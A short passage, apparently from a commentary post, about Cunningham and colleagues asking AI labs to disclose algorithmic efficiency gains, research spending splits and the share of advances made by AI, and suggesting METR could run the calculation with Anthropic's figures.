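To narrow the range, Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they split research spending between people, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Judging by the list that thezvi quotes, METR saw much of this information at Anthropic, so METR could probably do the calculation with real figures.
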